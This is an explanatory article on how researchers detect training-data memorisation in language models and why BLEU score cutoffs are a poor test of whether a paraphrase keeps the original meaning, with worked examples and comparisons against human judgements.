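# Paraphrase tests of memorisation in language models, and the limits of BLEU cutoffs for judging sameness of meaning

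## Memorisation, detectors and paraphrases

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of documents. The model can later reproduce some of those documents word for word. Publishers, privacy researchers and the people who run AI benchmarks have reasons to want to know when this has happened, so researchers have built a range of detectors. A detector, in the broad sense, is any procedure that scores a text or a model to decide whether some property holds, such as whether a certain article was in the training data.

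A paraphrase test helps show whether a detector responds to a text's wording or to its meaning. The tester rewords the text, keeps its meaning, and checks whether the detector's result changes. Researchers in this area also regularly need a rule for when two texts count as "the same", and they often base it on BLEU, which measures shared word sequences rather than meaning.

### Probability and loss

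A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model is given "So long and thanks for" and assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

Suppose the real text continues "all the". The loss on each token in the text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. For "all", that is −ln 0.44, or 0.82. With "all" now in the context, the model gives "the" a probability of 0.77, for a loss of 0.26. The average loss per token is 0.54. If the text had continued with "that" instead of "all", the first loss would have been 2.53. A model that gave every token in the text a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

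Training adjusts the network's weights to lower this average on the training text. A passage from the training data should therefore have a lower loss than a passage from elsewhere, other things being equal, which makes loss a natural place to look for traces of training. But passages usually differ in other ways that affect loss, and this causes much of the difficulty discussed below.

The probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. A fifty-token passage has a probability of about 0.005 if each token has a probability of 0.9, and roughly one in 10<sup>15</sup> if each has a probability of 0.5. Averaging the loss per token removes this effect and lets researchers compare texts of different lengths.

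### Three things called memorisation

In their survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024) found no universally accepted definition of memorisation. Another survey, *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), lists some definitions based on string matching and others based on differences in loss. In practice the word covers at least three things a model can do: assign a high probability to a training passage, reproduce the passage when prompted, and retain the facts in it.

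In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) consider a passage memorised when a model assigns it unusually high probability. High probability alone is not enough, because any competent model will assign high probability to a stock phrase, whether or not it trained on the document containing it. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab found that Pythia 6.9B completed a list of medical abbreviations exactly as it appeared in the training data, where the sequence occurred only once. This looked like memorisation after a single exposure, but a copy of the model saved before training reached that sequence produced the same completion.

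A claim of memorisation needs a baseline, and the obvious one is comparable text that the model did not train on. Cooper and colleagues gave the model OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of passages from Wikipedia. It reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of passages from its training data and 1.84% of passages from articles newer than that data. The second figure is the false-positive rate, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary predictability. With 50 tokens to match, the figures fell to 0.74% and 0.04%, so longer matches are rarer but much better evidence of memorisation.

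Reproduction on prompting is narrower than memorisation. *The New York Times* documented it when it sued OpenAI in December 2023, with a 127-page exhibit of GPT-4 continuing the newspaper's articles from their opening sentences. Researchers call the reproduction verbatim when it is word for word, and approximate when it contains small changes but still meets some cutoff on a similarity score. A model can assign a passage far more probability than chance or predictability would explain and still almost never produce it. For *The Da Vinci Code*, Cooper and colleagues found that 68.5% of the book met their threshold for memorisation by Llama 3.1 70B, with a later novel by the same author as the baseline. Only 12.3% of the book would come out verbatim, with 95% probability, within 100,000 attempts.

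A model can also retain a fact without retaining the sentence that stated it. Satvaty and colleagues give the example of a training sentence that contains John Smith's phone number. If a model later writes that somebody called John Smith yesterday, and includes the same number, it has disclosed the number without copying the sentence. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, call this factual memorisation, and they test for it by asking questions about facts that appeared in the model's training data only inside documents. Much of what people want from a language model is factual memorisation, such as the ability to explain why cats see well in the dark.

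The term "memorisation" is clearer if it refers only to a model's retention of particular training text. This retention is evident when the model assigns that text unusually high probability or reproduces it. Retention of facts can have a separate name.

### Wording and content can come apart

A language model is trained to predict the exact next token. It can do this by storing the sequence, or by learning what the passage is about and the general patterns of the language well enough that the tokens become easy to predict. Only the second method should help much with a paraphrase, where most of the tokens are different.

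Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, wrote passages about invented entities, such as a government of Mars, and inserted them into the training data of OLMo models. After each insertion they measured the probability of a key phrase in three settings: the original sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a new sentence that required combining several statements from the passage. The probability rose most in the original sentence, less in the paraphrase, and least in the new sentence. When the team inserted a fresh paraphrase each time instead of repeating the same passage, the gap between original and paraphrase almost disappeared. Repeating identical text raised the probability more at first, but the models lost that gain faster, and by the end of the run the two methods had reached about the same level.

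In FictionalQA, Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained models on documents about made-up events, including news stories, blog posts and terse structured fact sheets. The models fitted the fact sheets almost perfectly, with a training loss near zero, yet training on them produced the smallest gain on multiple-choice questions about the events, even though the sheets contained only facts. There were few fact sheets, so the models went through them many more times than through the stories, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of less variety from that of more repetition. Scores also rose on questions about events held out of training, so some of the gain came from familiarity with the style of the material. Still, memorising the wording almost perfectly did not guarantee that the models could use the content.

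Verbatim and more abstract memorisation are not always clearly separate inside the model either. The Stanford AI Lab researchers found that the opening of the first Harry Potter book triggers the continuation "perfectly normal, thank you very much" even after someone replaces the Dursleys with the Weasleys and changes nearby details such as "living at". The model reproduces the text verbatim, but the trigger is more abstract than the exact wording of the prompt.

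### Detectors that infer what a model was trained on

Membership inference means using a model's behaviour to decide whether a text was in its training data. Texts from the training data are called members, and comparable texts from outside it are called non-members. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes the task as a game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to draw an example from the training data or a new example from the same source. The adversary receives the example, queries the model, and guesses which it was. The simplest strategy is to answer "member" whenever the model's loss on the example falls below a cutoff.

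Researchers grade such a detector by its true-positive and false-positive rates. In an invented example, four members have losses of 1.0, 1.6, 2.2 and 3.0, and four non-members have losses of 1.4, 2.4, 2.8 and 3.4. With a cutoff of 2.3, the detector flags three of the four members, a true-positive rate of 75%. It also flags one of the four non-members, a false-positive rate of 25%. Lowering the cutoff to 1.2 removes the false positive, but the detector then catches only one member.

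AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures a detector's performance across all cutoffs. Google's *Classification* lesson for developers explains that it is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. In the example, the member has the lower loss in eleven of the sixteen possible pairs of a member and a non-member, so the AUC is 11/16, or about 0.69. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.0.

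A detector with a respectable AUC can still be useless. If 1,000 of the million articles in an archive were in the training data, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 10,000 articles. Even if it caught every member, more than nine in ten of its flags would be wrong. Carlini and colleagues therefore call for reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate. In their example, a loss cutoff applied to an image classifier was right 60% of the time overall, but 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where its predictions of membership should have been most reliable.

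On language models these detectors have a mixed record, and the mixture depends heavily on the kind of training:

- On pre-trained models, whose training data is a huge general collection that they mostly pass through once, simple detectors do badly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, took members from before a fixed point in a model's training and non-members from after it, so that both came from one shuffled pool. Six published methods, on Pythia models of five sizes, scored AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513.
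- More expensive methods do somewhat better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models of their own to learn how the loss on a text differs with and without that text in training. Under ordinary training conditions the AUC ran from 0.547 to 0.699, depending on the size of the model under attack, and larger models were not consistently easier targets. It reached 0.797 for a model that went through its data ten times.
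- Fine-tuned models, which have had further training on a smaller and more specialised set, are easier targets. The method in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) averaged an AUC of 0.826, and on one data set it caught 19.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%.

A detector can also identify training texts that the model is very unlikely to reproduce. Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues' method ranked as most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 were in it. Extracting even the easiest of those with 90% confidence would have taken about 230,000 attempts.

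### Detectors that are themselves trained on examples

Other detectors are classifiers. Their makers label example texts (as toxic or harmless, for instance) and train a network to predict the labels. Such a detector need not concern another model's training data, but it may have memorised its own. Carlini and colleagues cite a demonstration that standard neural networks can learn a data set with entirely random labels. Random labels can't be predicted from the examples, so the network must have memorised them.

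A classifier can also learn to rely on wording that merely correlates with the label. Jurafsky and Martin note that toxicity classifiers wrongly flag harmless text by speakers of minority dialects such as African American English. A similar problem affected WikiMIA, a popular benchmark for membership detectors, which used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. Wang and colleagues recount that a plain classifier, using only the words in the articles and no language model, identified 94.7% of the members at a false-positive rate of 5%. It outperformed the best membership detector on the benchmark. The classifier had learned to tell old articles from new ones, so high scores on WikiMIA are poor evidence that a detector has found any trace of training.

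### Five degrees of sameness

"The same text" can mean several things. To compare them, we can start with an invented original sentence: "The harbour council closed the old lighthouse in March after a storm cracked its lantern room."

| Degree | Version of the sentence | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The harbour council closed the old lighthouse in March after a storm cracked its lantern room. | Nothing |
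| Near-verbatim copy | The harbor council closed the old lighthouse in March, after a storm cracked its lantern room. | Spelling and punctuation |
| Fuzzy duplicate | The harbour council reopened the old lighthouse in May after a storm cracked its lantern room. | Some tokens, here with a change of meaning |
| Paraphrase | Port officials shut down the ageing beacon in March, once bad weather had split the chamber housing its lamp. | Nearly all the wording, but not the meaning |
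| Same topic | Storms often force coastal towns to spend heavily on repairing old lighthouses. | Wording and meaning |

The scale runs from more shared wording to less, but similarity in meaning does not always decrease along with it. If a comma counts as a token, the near-verbatim copy and the fuzzy duplicate are each two edits away from the original, yet the near-verbatim copy reports the same event and the fuzzy duplicate reports the reverse. The definition of a fuzzy duplicate allows a change in meaning but does not require one.

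Real studies also set the boundary in different places. Cooper and colleagues treat near-duplicates as members, reasoning that the model was trained on the content despite small variations, and in one experiment they allow up to five token edits in a fifty-token passage. The paraphrases of Chang and colleagues are close to the fuzzy end of the scale. In their published example, "historically known" becomes "previously recognized" and "significant political reform" becomes "substantial political transformation", while the order of the clauses and the closing phrase stay the same. A detector could work on that sort of rewording and still fail on the lighthouse paraphrase above.

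This raises the questions of whether a given detector responds to a text's wording or its meaning, and whether a score built from n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) can show which of two texts shares a meaning with a third. The lighthouse example gives some reason to doubt that such a score can. Of the fifteen pairs of neighbouring words in the original sentence, eleven survive in the fuzzy duplicate, where the lighthouse reopens, but only one, "in March", survives in the paraphrase.

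## How BLEU is computed and what a cutoff permits

BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", is computed partly by counting shared word pairs, as with the lighthouse sentences. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) proposed the score in *BLEU* as a cheap substitute for human judges of machine translation. They assumed that a good machine translation resembles one by a professional translator, so the score compares a candidate, the text under examination, with a reference, the text it should resemble. In a memorisation study, the candidate is usually the model's output, and the reference is the passage from the training data.

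### The formula

BLEU starts from n-gram precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Repeating a word can inflate it. Papineni and colleagues give the example of a candidate that consists of "the" seven times, with "The cat is on the mat" as a reference. Every word of the candidate occurs in the reference, so the precision is 7/7. To prevent this, they use clipping, which caps the credit for each n-gram at the number of times it occurs in the reference. "The" occurs twice there, so the precision falls to 2/7.

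The standard version computes clipped precisions for runs of one, two, three and four words, written p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>4</sub>. It takes their geometric mean, which is the fourth root of their product, and multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, BP:

BLEU = BP × (p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × p<sub>3</sub> × p<sub>4</sub>)<sup>1/4</sup>

Papineni and colleagues write the same formula with logarithms, as BP × exp(Σ w<sub>n</sub> log p<sub>n</sub>), where each of the four weights w<sub>n</sub> is 1/4. They chose a geometric mean because precision falls roughly exponentially as the runs get longer.

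The brevity penalty (BP) lowers the scores of short candidates, which can have high precision even if they omit most of the reference. For example, the candidate "of the" has perfect precision against any reference that contains the phrase. If the candidate has c words and the reference has r, BP is 1 when c ≥ r and e<sup>1−r/c</sup> when c < r. A 40-word candidate with a 50-word reference has a BP of e<sup>−0.25</sup>, or about 0.78. Long candidates need no separate penalty, because the extra words already lower the precision. The score lies between 0 and 1, and an identical text scores 1.

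### One pair by hand

In the lighthouse example, the reference is the original sentence, "The harbour council closed the old lighthouse in March after a storm cracked its lantern room". The candidate is the fuzzy duplicate, in which the council "reopened" the lighthouse "in May". Both have 16 words, so the brevity penalty is 1.

| Length of run | Runs in the candidate | Also in the reference | Precision |
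|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 16 | 14 | 0.875 |
| 2 words | 15 | 11 | 0.733 |
| 3 words | 14 | 8 | 0.571 |
| 4 words | 13 | 5 | 0.385 |

The product of the four precisions is 0.141, and its fourth root is 0.61. The two new words remove only two of the sixteen single-word matches, but they break eight of the thirteen four-word runs. Most of what follows results from this larger effect on longer runs.

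### A score for whole systems

Papineni and colleagues built BLEU to compare translation systems over a whole set of test documents. They divide the total number of clipped matches across all sentences by the total number of n-grams. The brevity penalty also uses total lengths. A sentence that shares no four-word run with its reference adds no four-word matches, but p<sub>4</sub> stays above zero if any other sentence has one.

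Papineni and colleagues also warned that scores for individual sentences will often differ from human judgement. A system that writes "East Asian economy" scores much lower on the longer runs of words if all the references read "economy of East Asia". They accepted this because all the systems being compared are scored against the same references, so these effects tend to cancel out over hundreds of sentences.

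A memorisation cutoff lacks this protection because it is applied to one short passage with one reference, so an unlucky choice of words can change the yes-or-no result. The geometric mean makes this worse, because a sentence with no matching four-word run scores zero however many shorter runs it shares, as Chen and Cherry (2014) point out in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*.

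### What a cutoff of 0.75 allows

In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) count a model's output as memorised when its BLEU score against the true continuation is above 0.75. We can use the BLEU formula to work out how much an output can differ from the true continuation and still score above that cutoff.

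Suppose a model reproduces a 50-token passage but replaces some of the tokens. The passage contains 50 single tokens, 49 pairs, 48 runs of three and 47 runs of four. A replaced token in the middle of the passage belongs to one single-token run, two pairs, three runs of three and four runs of four, and it breaks all of them. If k replacements stand at least four tokens apart, and none is within three tokens of either end, no run contains two of them and the damage simply adds up:

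- p<sub>1</sub> = 1 − k/50
- p<sub>2</sub> = 1 − 2k/49
- p<sub>3</sub> = 1 − 3k/48
- p<sub>4</sub> = 1 − 4k/47

This assumes that the new tokens create no accidental matches. The lengths are equal, so there is no brevity penalty. With four replacements, the precisions are 0.920, 0.837, 0.750 and 0.660, and the score is 0.786, which passes. With five replacements, they are 0.900, 0.796, 0.688 and 0.574, and the score is 0.729, which fails.

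Adjacent replacements lower the score less than scattered ones, because they break many of the same runs. Replacing a block of m tokens in the middle of the passage breaks m runs of one token, m + 1 runs of two, m + 2 runs of three and m + 3 runs of four. A block of ten gives a score of 0.762 and passes, while a block of eleven gives 0.741 and fails. A block at the end of the passage lowers the score even less, because it breaks only m runs of each length. A model could reproduce the first 38 tokens, write 12 completely different ones, and still pass with 0.752.

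Length matters too. The same calculation for passages of 20 and 200 tokens gives these limits:

| Tokens in the passage | Isolated replacements that pass | One more | Replacements in one middle block that pass | One more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 (0.858) | 2 (0.708) | 2 (0.803) | 3 (0.748) |
| 50 | 4 (0.786) | 5 (0.729) | 10 (0.762) | 11 (0.741) |
| 200 | 19 (0.752) | 20 (0.739) | 48 (0.751) | 49 (0.746) |

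A BLEU cutoff of 0.75 can allow changes to 5% of a passage or to 24% of it, depending on the passage's length and where the changes fall. It means roughly "three quarters the same" only for a long passage with all its changes in one place. Two studies that use 0.75 on passages of different lengths are applying different standards, so their rates of memorisation aren't directly comparable.

The rule can also give odd results for passages of the same length. A 50-word passage fails if it differs from its source only in five scattered American spellings, but passes if the only difference is a ten-word clause replaced by a false one.

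### Two ways to be wrong about meaning

A score above the cutoff does not guarantee that two texts agree. Here is an invented passage of exactly 50 words:

> The harbour council met on Tuesday to decide the future of the old lighthouse, whose lantern room cracked in a storm last March. After two hours of argument, and a long report from its engineers, the council voted to save the tower, and it will publish its reasons next week.

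Replacing "save" with "demolish" reverses the decision described in the passage, but keeps 49 of its 50 words, 47 of 49 word pairs, 45 of 48 three-word sequences and 43 of 47 four-word sequences, for a BLEU score of 0.948. Writing "voted not to save the tower" instead gives 0.949, and both scores are well above the cutoff.

BLEU can also make the opposite error and give a faithful paraphrase a score of zero. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the lighthouse paraphrase ("Port officials shut down the ageing beacon...") shares 5 of its 19 words with the original, and the longest shared run is "in March". The three-word and four-word precisions are therefore zero. Because BLEU multiplies the precisions together, the paraphrase scores zero, compared with 0.61 for the sentence in which the lighthouse was reopened.

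Both errors are easy to reproduce with pairs that other people have written. *Paraphrase Generation Evaluation Powered by an LLM* (Lemesle, Chevelu and colleagues, 2025) includes a small handmade set of pairs that are obvious to people but difficult for automatic scores. "He can't take the joke" and "He can't take the joker" differ in meaning, but their BLEU score is 0.67. Another pair has the same meaning, with one question asking how it feels to be pregnant and the other how it looks "to have a bun in the oven". Their score is zero because they share no four-word run.

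Two competent translations of the same article are, in effect, paraphrases of each other. In Papineni and colleagues' test on about 500 sentences of news, a human translator scored 0.257 against two reference translations and 0.347 against four. These scores are far below 0.75, though they cover a whole test set and do not convert neatly into scores for single passages. A Google guide reproduced in *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* (2021) describes scores above 0.60 as often better than human quality.

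Two people writing independently about the same event will almost never reach a BLEU score of 0.75 on a 50-word passage, unless the passage is boilerplate, so a score that high is good evidence of copied wording. It is weak evidence that the copy preserves the meaning, and a score below the cutoff is no evidence that the meanings differ. The constructed pairs show only that both errors can happen. Measuring how often they happen requires studies with human annotators.

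### Settings that move the score

Post (2018) argues in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* that BLEU is a family of methods with adjustable settings, and that papers often omit the settings. Most of the evidence on the effects of these settings comes from translation research, where differences in settings make systems harder to compare. The settings can also change whether a passage meets a fixed cutoff.

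**Tokenisation.** BLEU needs texts already split into units, and there are several reasonable ways to split them. The near-verbatim copy of the lighthouse sentence differs from the original by one spelling ("harbor") and one comma after "March":

| How the text is split | BLEU | At a cutoff of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Words only, punctuation removed | 0.88 | Pass |
| Punctuation marks as separate tokens | 0.73 | Fail |
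| Split at spaces, so that "March," is one token | 0.69 | Fail |

Post measured the effect on complete test sets by scoring one translation system's output under different common schemes. The scores differed by at most 1.8 points out of 100, and by about 1 point on average. Scores for single passages and unusual kinds of text can change much more. Müller, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses*, scored one pair of sign-language transcriptions at 25.6 with a standard tokeniser and 10.2 without it. The tokeniser splits off the transcriptions' notation symbols, which then match one another trivially. The choice is even more basic for languages written without spaces. The documentation of SacreBLEU, a scoring tool Post released to standardise these settings, shows the same Japanese output scoring 2.1 with the default tokeniser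 and 14.5 with one made for Japanese.

Capitalisation also affects the score. Papineni and colleagues ignored case, whereas SacreBLEU is case-sensitive by default. If a model reproduces a passage perfectly but entirely in capitals, it scores 1 when case is ignored and close to zero otherwise.

Smoothing methods replace zero counts with small positive numbers, so that one run length without a match does not reduce the whole score to zero. Chen and Cherry compared seven of them. One substitutes a fixed small count, such as 0.1. Another adds 1 to both the matches and the total for each run length above one word. A third gives the first run length without a match a count of 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on. These three methods give the lighthouse paraphrase scores of 0.03, 0.10 and 0.05 instead of zero.

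All of those scores are far below 0.75, so smoothing does not lift the paraphrases to the cutoff. It can change the result for short copies. A 20-token passage with three adjacent replacements in the middle scores 0.748 without smoothing and fails. Adding 1 to the counts raises the score to 0.760, so the passage passes.

Default smoothing also differs between software packages. NLTK, a popular Python toolkit for processing language, applies none, as Lee, Li and colleagues document in *Source code for nltk.translate.bleu_score*. SacreBLEU uses the method that halves the count each time. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and tools, documents another SacreBLEU option, which leaves out any run length with no matches, and recommends it for single sentences.

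*On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* shows how much such choices can change BLEU scores. It used six BLEU variants from earlier papers to score the same outputs from programs that write short descriptions of computer code. One program's score ranged from 12.1 to 40.2 out of 100. Another program scored 52.0 and 26.3 under two variants that both score single sentences without smoothing, so even the label "unsmoothed sentence BLEU" did not determine the score.

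Swapping the candidate and the reference can change the verdict when the two texts differ in length. If they have the same number of tokens, the score stays the same because the matches and totals do not change. Suppose a model reproduces the first 38 tokens of a 50-token passage and stops. With the model's text as the candidate, every precision is 1, but the brevity penalty lowers the score to 0.729, which fails. With the training passage as the candidate, there is no brevity penalty, but only 38 of its 50 tokens have a match, and the score is 0.752, which passes. Cutting every text to 50 of the model's own tokens does not fully solve this, since 50 tokens can contain different numbers of words.

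More references raise the score, because an n-gram needs to occur in only one of them. Post reports one English–Finnish system that scored 22.0 with one reference and 25.3 with two. A study that uses every similar passage in the training data as a reference is therefore more lenient than one that uses only the true continuation.

Papineni and colleagues' formula and NLTK give BLEU scores from 0 to 1, while SacreBLEU and most translation papers multiply them by 100. A cutoff of 0.75 applied by mistake to SacreBLEU's output would accept nearly everything, including the lighthouse paraphrase, which scores only about 5 on that scale.

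Post proposes resolving these ambiguities by letting the scoring tool do all the processing of the reference and publishing the settings. SacreBLEU prints a short signature that records the number of references, the treatment of capitals, the tokeniser, the smoothing method and the software version. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), which examined 769 translation papers, found that researchers often do not report these signatures. Memorisation studies also leave settings unreported. Ippolito and colleagues state that they used NLTK with its default parameters, which settles the smoothing and the weights but not the tokenisation, because NLTK's function expects text that the user has already split into tokens.

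### Other measures of overlap

Three other scores often appear beside BLEU or in place of it:

- Edit distance, in the character-based form that Lemesle and colleagues describe, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other, usually divided by the length of the longer text.
- ROUGE-L, which *Large Language Models for Code Summarization* (2024) lists among a family of scores for generated summaries, uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.
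- Jaccard overlap is the number of distinct words or n-grams that the two texts share, divided by the number of distinct ones in both texts together.

The layout of changes affects these measures differently. Replacing ten tokens in a 50-token passage counts as ten token edits wherever they fall, but BLEU is about 0.40 if the replacements are evenly scattered and 0.76 if they form a block in the middle. None of the three measures captures meaning. On all three, the sentence in which the lighthouse reopens is closer to the original than the faithful paraphrase is. It is two word edits from the original rather than sixteen, its longest shared sequence is fourteen words rather than four, and its Jaccard overlap is 0.76 rather than 0.14.

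## How well n-gram scores track human judgements of meaning

Researchers have been comparing BLEU scores with human judgements for longer in machine translation than in any other field. They usually report a correlation, which is 1 when score and judgement rise together in a straight line, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and negative when one falls as the other rises.

### Ratings of translations

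*Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) compared BLEU scores with human ratings from a 2005 evaluation of Arabic–English translation by NIST, the US standards agency. Judges rated each sentence from 1 to 5 for adequacy, meaning how much of the reference's content it expressed, and separately for fluency. The entry they ranked first came sixth on BLEU. English speakers had produced it by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. Across all seven entries, BLEU accounted for 14% of the variation in adequacy. Without the human-edited entry, it accounted for 87%, but the other six were all statistical systems of one type trained on the same data.

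In one sentence, the human-edited entry used "will not attend" where the reference had "would boycott", and "interfering" where it had "meddling". The two judges gave it 5 and 4 for adequacy. Another translation with about as many matching n-grams left out the boycott, and the judges gave it 3 and 2.

Callison-Burch and colleagues also showed that BLEU constrains word order only loosely. If you cut a candidate wherever a pair of neighbouring words does not match the reference, you can shuffle the pieces without lowering the score, because every matching run stays intact. A candidate with k words and b matching pairs has (k − b)! such orderings. The fuzzy duplicate of the lighthouse sentence has 16 words and 11 matching pairs, which gives 120 orderings. One of them, "After a storm cracked its lantern room the old lighthouse in reopened the harbour council May", scores the same 0.61. Even a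 high cutoff allows this. A 50-token passage with four isolated replacements passes a cutoff of 0.75, and so do all 362,880 orderings of its nine pieces.

*A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluation from 34 papers. Reiter counted correlations of 0.85 or more as high, 0.70 to 0.85 as medium, and anything lower as low, following a standard used in medicine to judge whether a laboratory measurement can stand in for a patient's health. Most correlations were medium or high for whole translation systems, but low for individual translated texts and for programs that generate text rather than translate it. Reiter concluded that the evidence does not support using BLEU to evaluate individual texts.

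Correlation with human judgements varied widely even for whole systems. Over ten years of the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) competition, it ranged from −0.43 to 0.83 for English-to-German news, so a high correlation in one setting does not reliably predict a high correlation in another.

Outliers also inflated some of the high correlations. A system far worse than its competitors gets low scores from both BLEU and human raters, which can raise the overall correlation. For English–Kazakh at WMT 2019, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found a correlation of 0.85 across eleven systems, which fell to 0.58 when they removed two outliers. They then examined 1,362 pairs of systems. Gains of one or two BLEU points, the size most papers reported, matched a real improvement in human ratings only about half the time. In about a quarter of the pairs three to five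 points apart, human raters judged the two systems to be similar in quality.

Almost any similarity score for memorisation will look good if it is validated on a sample made up mostly of exact copies and unrelated passages. The pairs in between are more informative because they are harder to classify correctly with a cutoff.

### Where BLEU works

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to compare translation systems, and it does this well, especially when the systems are closely related. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, compared scores with human ratings for 6,530 pairs of translation systems. Human raters agreed with a two-point BLEU gain about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time, barely better than chance, when different teams had built the two systems. Related systems tend to choose similar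 words, so a difference in overlap is more likely to reflect a difference in quality.

Averaging scores over many outputs also helps. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) points out that automatic scores vary less than human ratings, so they can sometimes reveal a consistent difference between two systems that a human evaluation of ordinary size would miss.

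BLEU can still compete with much newer methods. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that BLEU scored 0.770 for agreement with human rankings of whole translation systems, across 14 language pairs. COMET-22, a neural network trained on human ratings, scored 0.709, and the language model GPT-4.1 scored 0.849. COMET-22 trailed BLEU partly because of translation systems whose developers had probably tuned them to raise such scores. Without those systems, COMET-22 and BLEU were level.

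The order changed on single segments, which were roughly paragraphs, with BLEU agreeing with human rankings of two translations of the same segment 54.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 only 48.9%. Both figures are better than guessing, because ties count as a third outcome, but the best method reached only 55.8%. Lavie and colleagues suggest that unusually difficult texts, longer segments and a wider range of languages may explain why simple overlap scores did relatively well, which they had not done in recent years.

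A memorisation cutoff classifies one passage at a time, so the segment results are the relevant ones. But they concern translation quality, and a clumsy translation can fully preserve the meaning. Testing directly whether n-gram scores track meaning requires pairs that people have labelled as having the same meaning or not.

### PAWS and the overlap shortcut

Ordinary collections of paraphrases make word overlap look like a better guide to meaning than it is. In a set of 400,000 question pairs from Quora, about 1,000 pairs contain exactly the same words in different orders. 80% of those are paraphrases, so a classifier that learns to treat questions with the same words as paraphrases will do well there.

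In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built 108,463 sentence pairs to remove this shortcut. They started with sentences from Quora and Wikipedia and swapped words of the same grammatical type, using a language model to keep the results natural. A swap can turn "flights from New York to Florida" into "flights from Florida to New York". Because swapping mostly changes the meaning, they also translated the Wikipedia sentences into German and back, which mostly preserves it. Five people judged each pair, and the experiments used only pairs on which at least four agreed.

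After training on Quora data, BERT, then a leading language model, classified 90.5% of ordinary Quora pairs correctly, but only 33.5% of the PAWS pairs from Quora. About 31% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so BERT did hardly better than a program that answers "paraphrase" every time. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to its training raised its accuracy on the PAWS pairs to 85.0%, with no loss on the ordinary pairs. A simpler model improved only from 29.0% to 30.0% with the added training, because it represented each sentence by its words and word pairs, which left out the necessary information about structure.

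BLEU is harder to fool than that simple model because swapping words breaks longer runs of words. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, "Jerry looks over Tom's shoulder and gets punched" scores 0.41 against the version with the names swapped. "The team also toured in Australia in 1953" scores 0.77 against the paraphrase that puts "In 1953" first. A cutoff of 0.75 classifies both pairs correctly, but it would not do so in a longer text, where one swap breaks a much smaller share of the runs.

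PAWS tests sentence pairs that have high word overlap but different meanings. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) instead collects paraphrases that share as little wording as possible. A score that tracks meaning would have to be low for the first kind of pair and high for the second.

### Scores against human labels

Lemesle and colleagues, whose "joke" and "joker" pair appeared earlier, compared BLEU and several alternatives on five sets of pairs with human labels:

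- MRPC contains sentences from news articles.
- PAWS is an 8,000-pair portion of the collection described above.
- MCPG contains the output of an older paraphrasing program.
- The LLM set contains rewordings by the language models Mistral and Llama 2.
- HC is the small handmade set.

For each score and each set, they searched for the cutoff that gave the most correct answers. This makes the scores look more accurate than they would be in practice, since a real user has to choose a cutoff without seeing the labels. Their own score, ParaPLUIE, also has a fixed cutoff of zero, and the table shows its accuracy at that cutoff.

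| Set | Pairs | Share that are paraphrases | Best BLEU cutoff | BLEU accuracy | ParaPLUIE accuracy at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 5,801 | 67% | 0.00 | 67% | 75% |
| PAWS | 8,000 | 44% | 0.67 | 67% | 75% |
| MCPG | 146 | 69% | 0.53 | 76% | 90% |
| LLM | 578 | 79% | 0.00 | 79% | 79% |
| HC | 200 | 50% | 0.00 | 50% | 86% |

On three of the five sets, the best BLEU cutoff was zero, which labels every pair a paraphrase, so its accuracy was just the share of pairs that are paraphrases. On the handmade set, BLEU was higher on average for pairs with different meanings (0.24) than for paraphrases (0.18). On PAWS, paraphrases averaged 0.62 and other pairs 0.49, but the two groups overlapped heavily.

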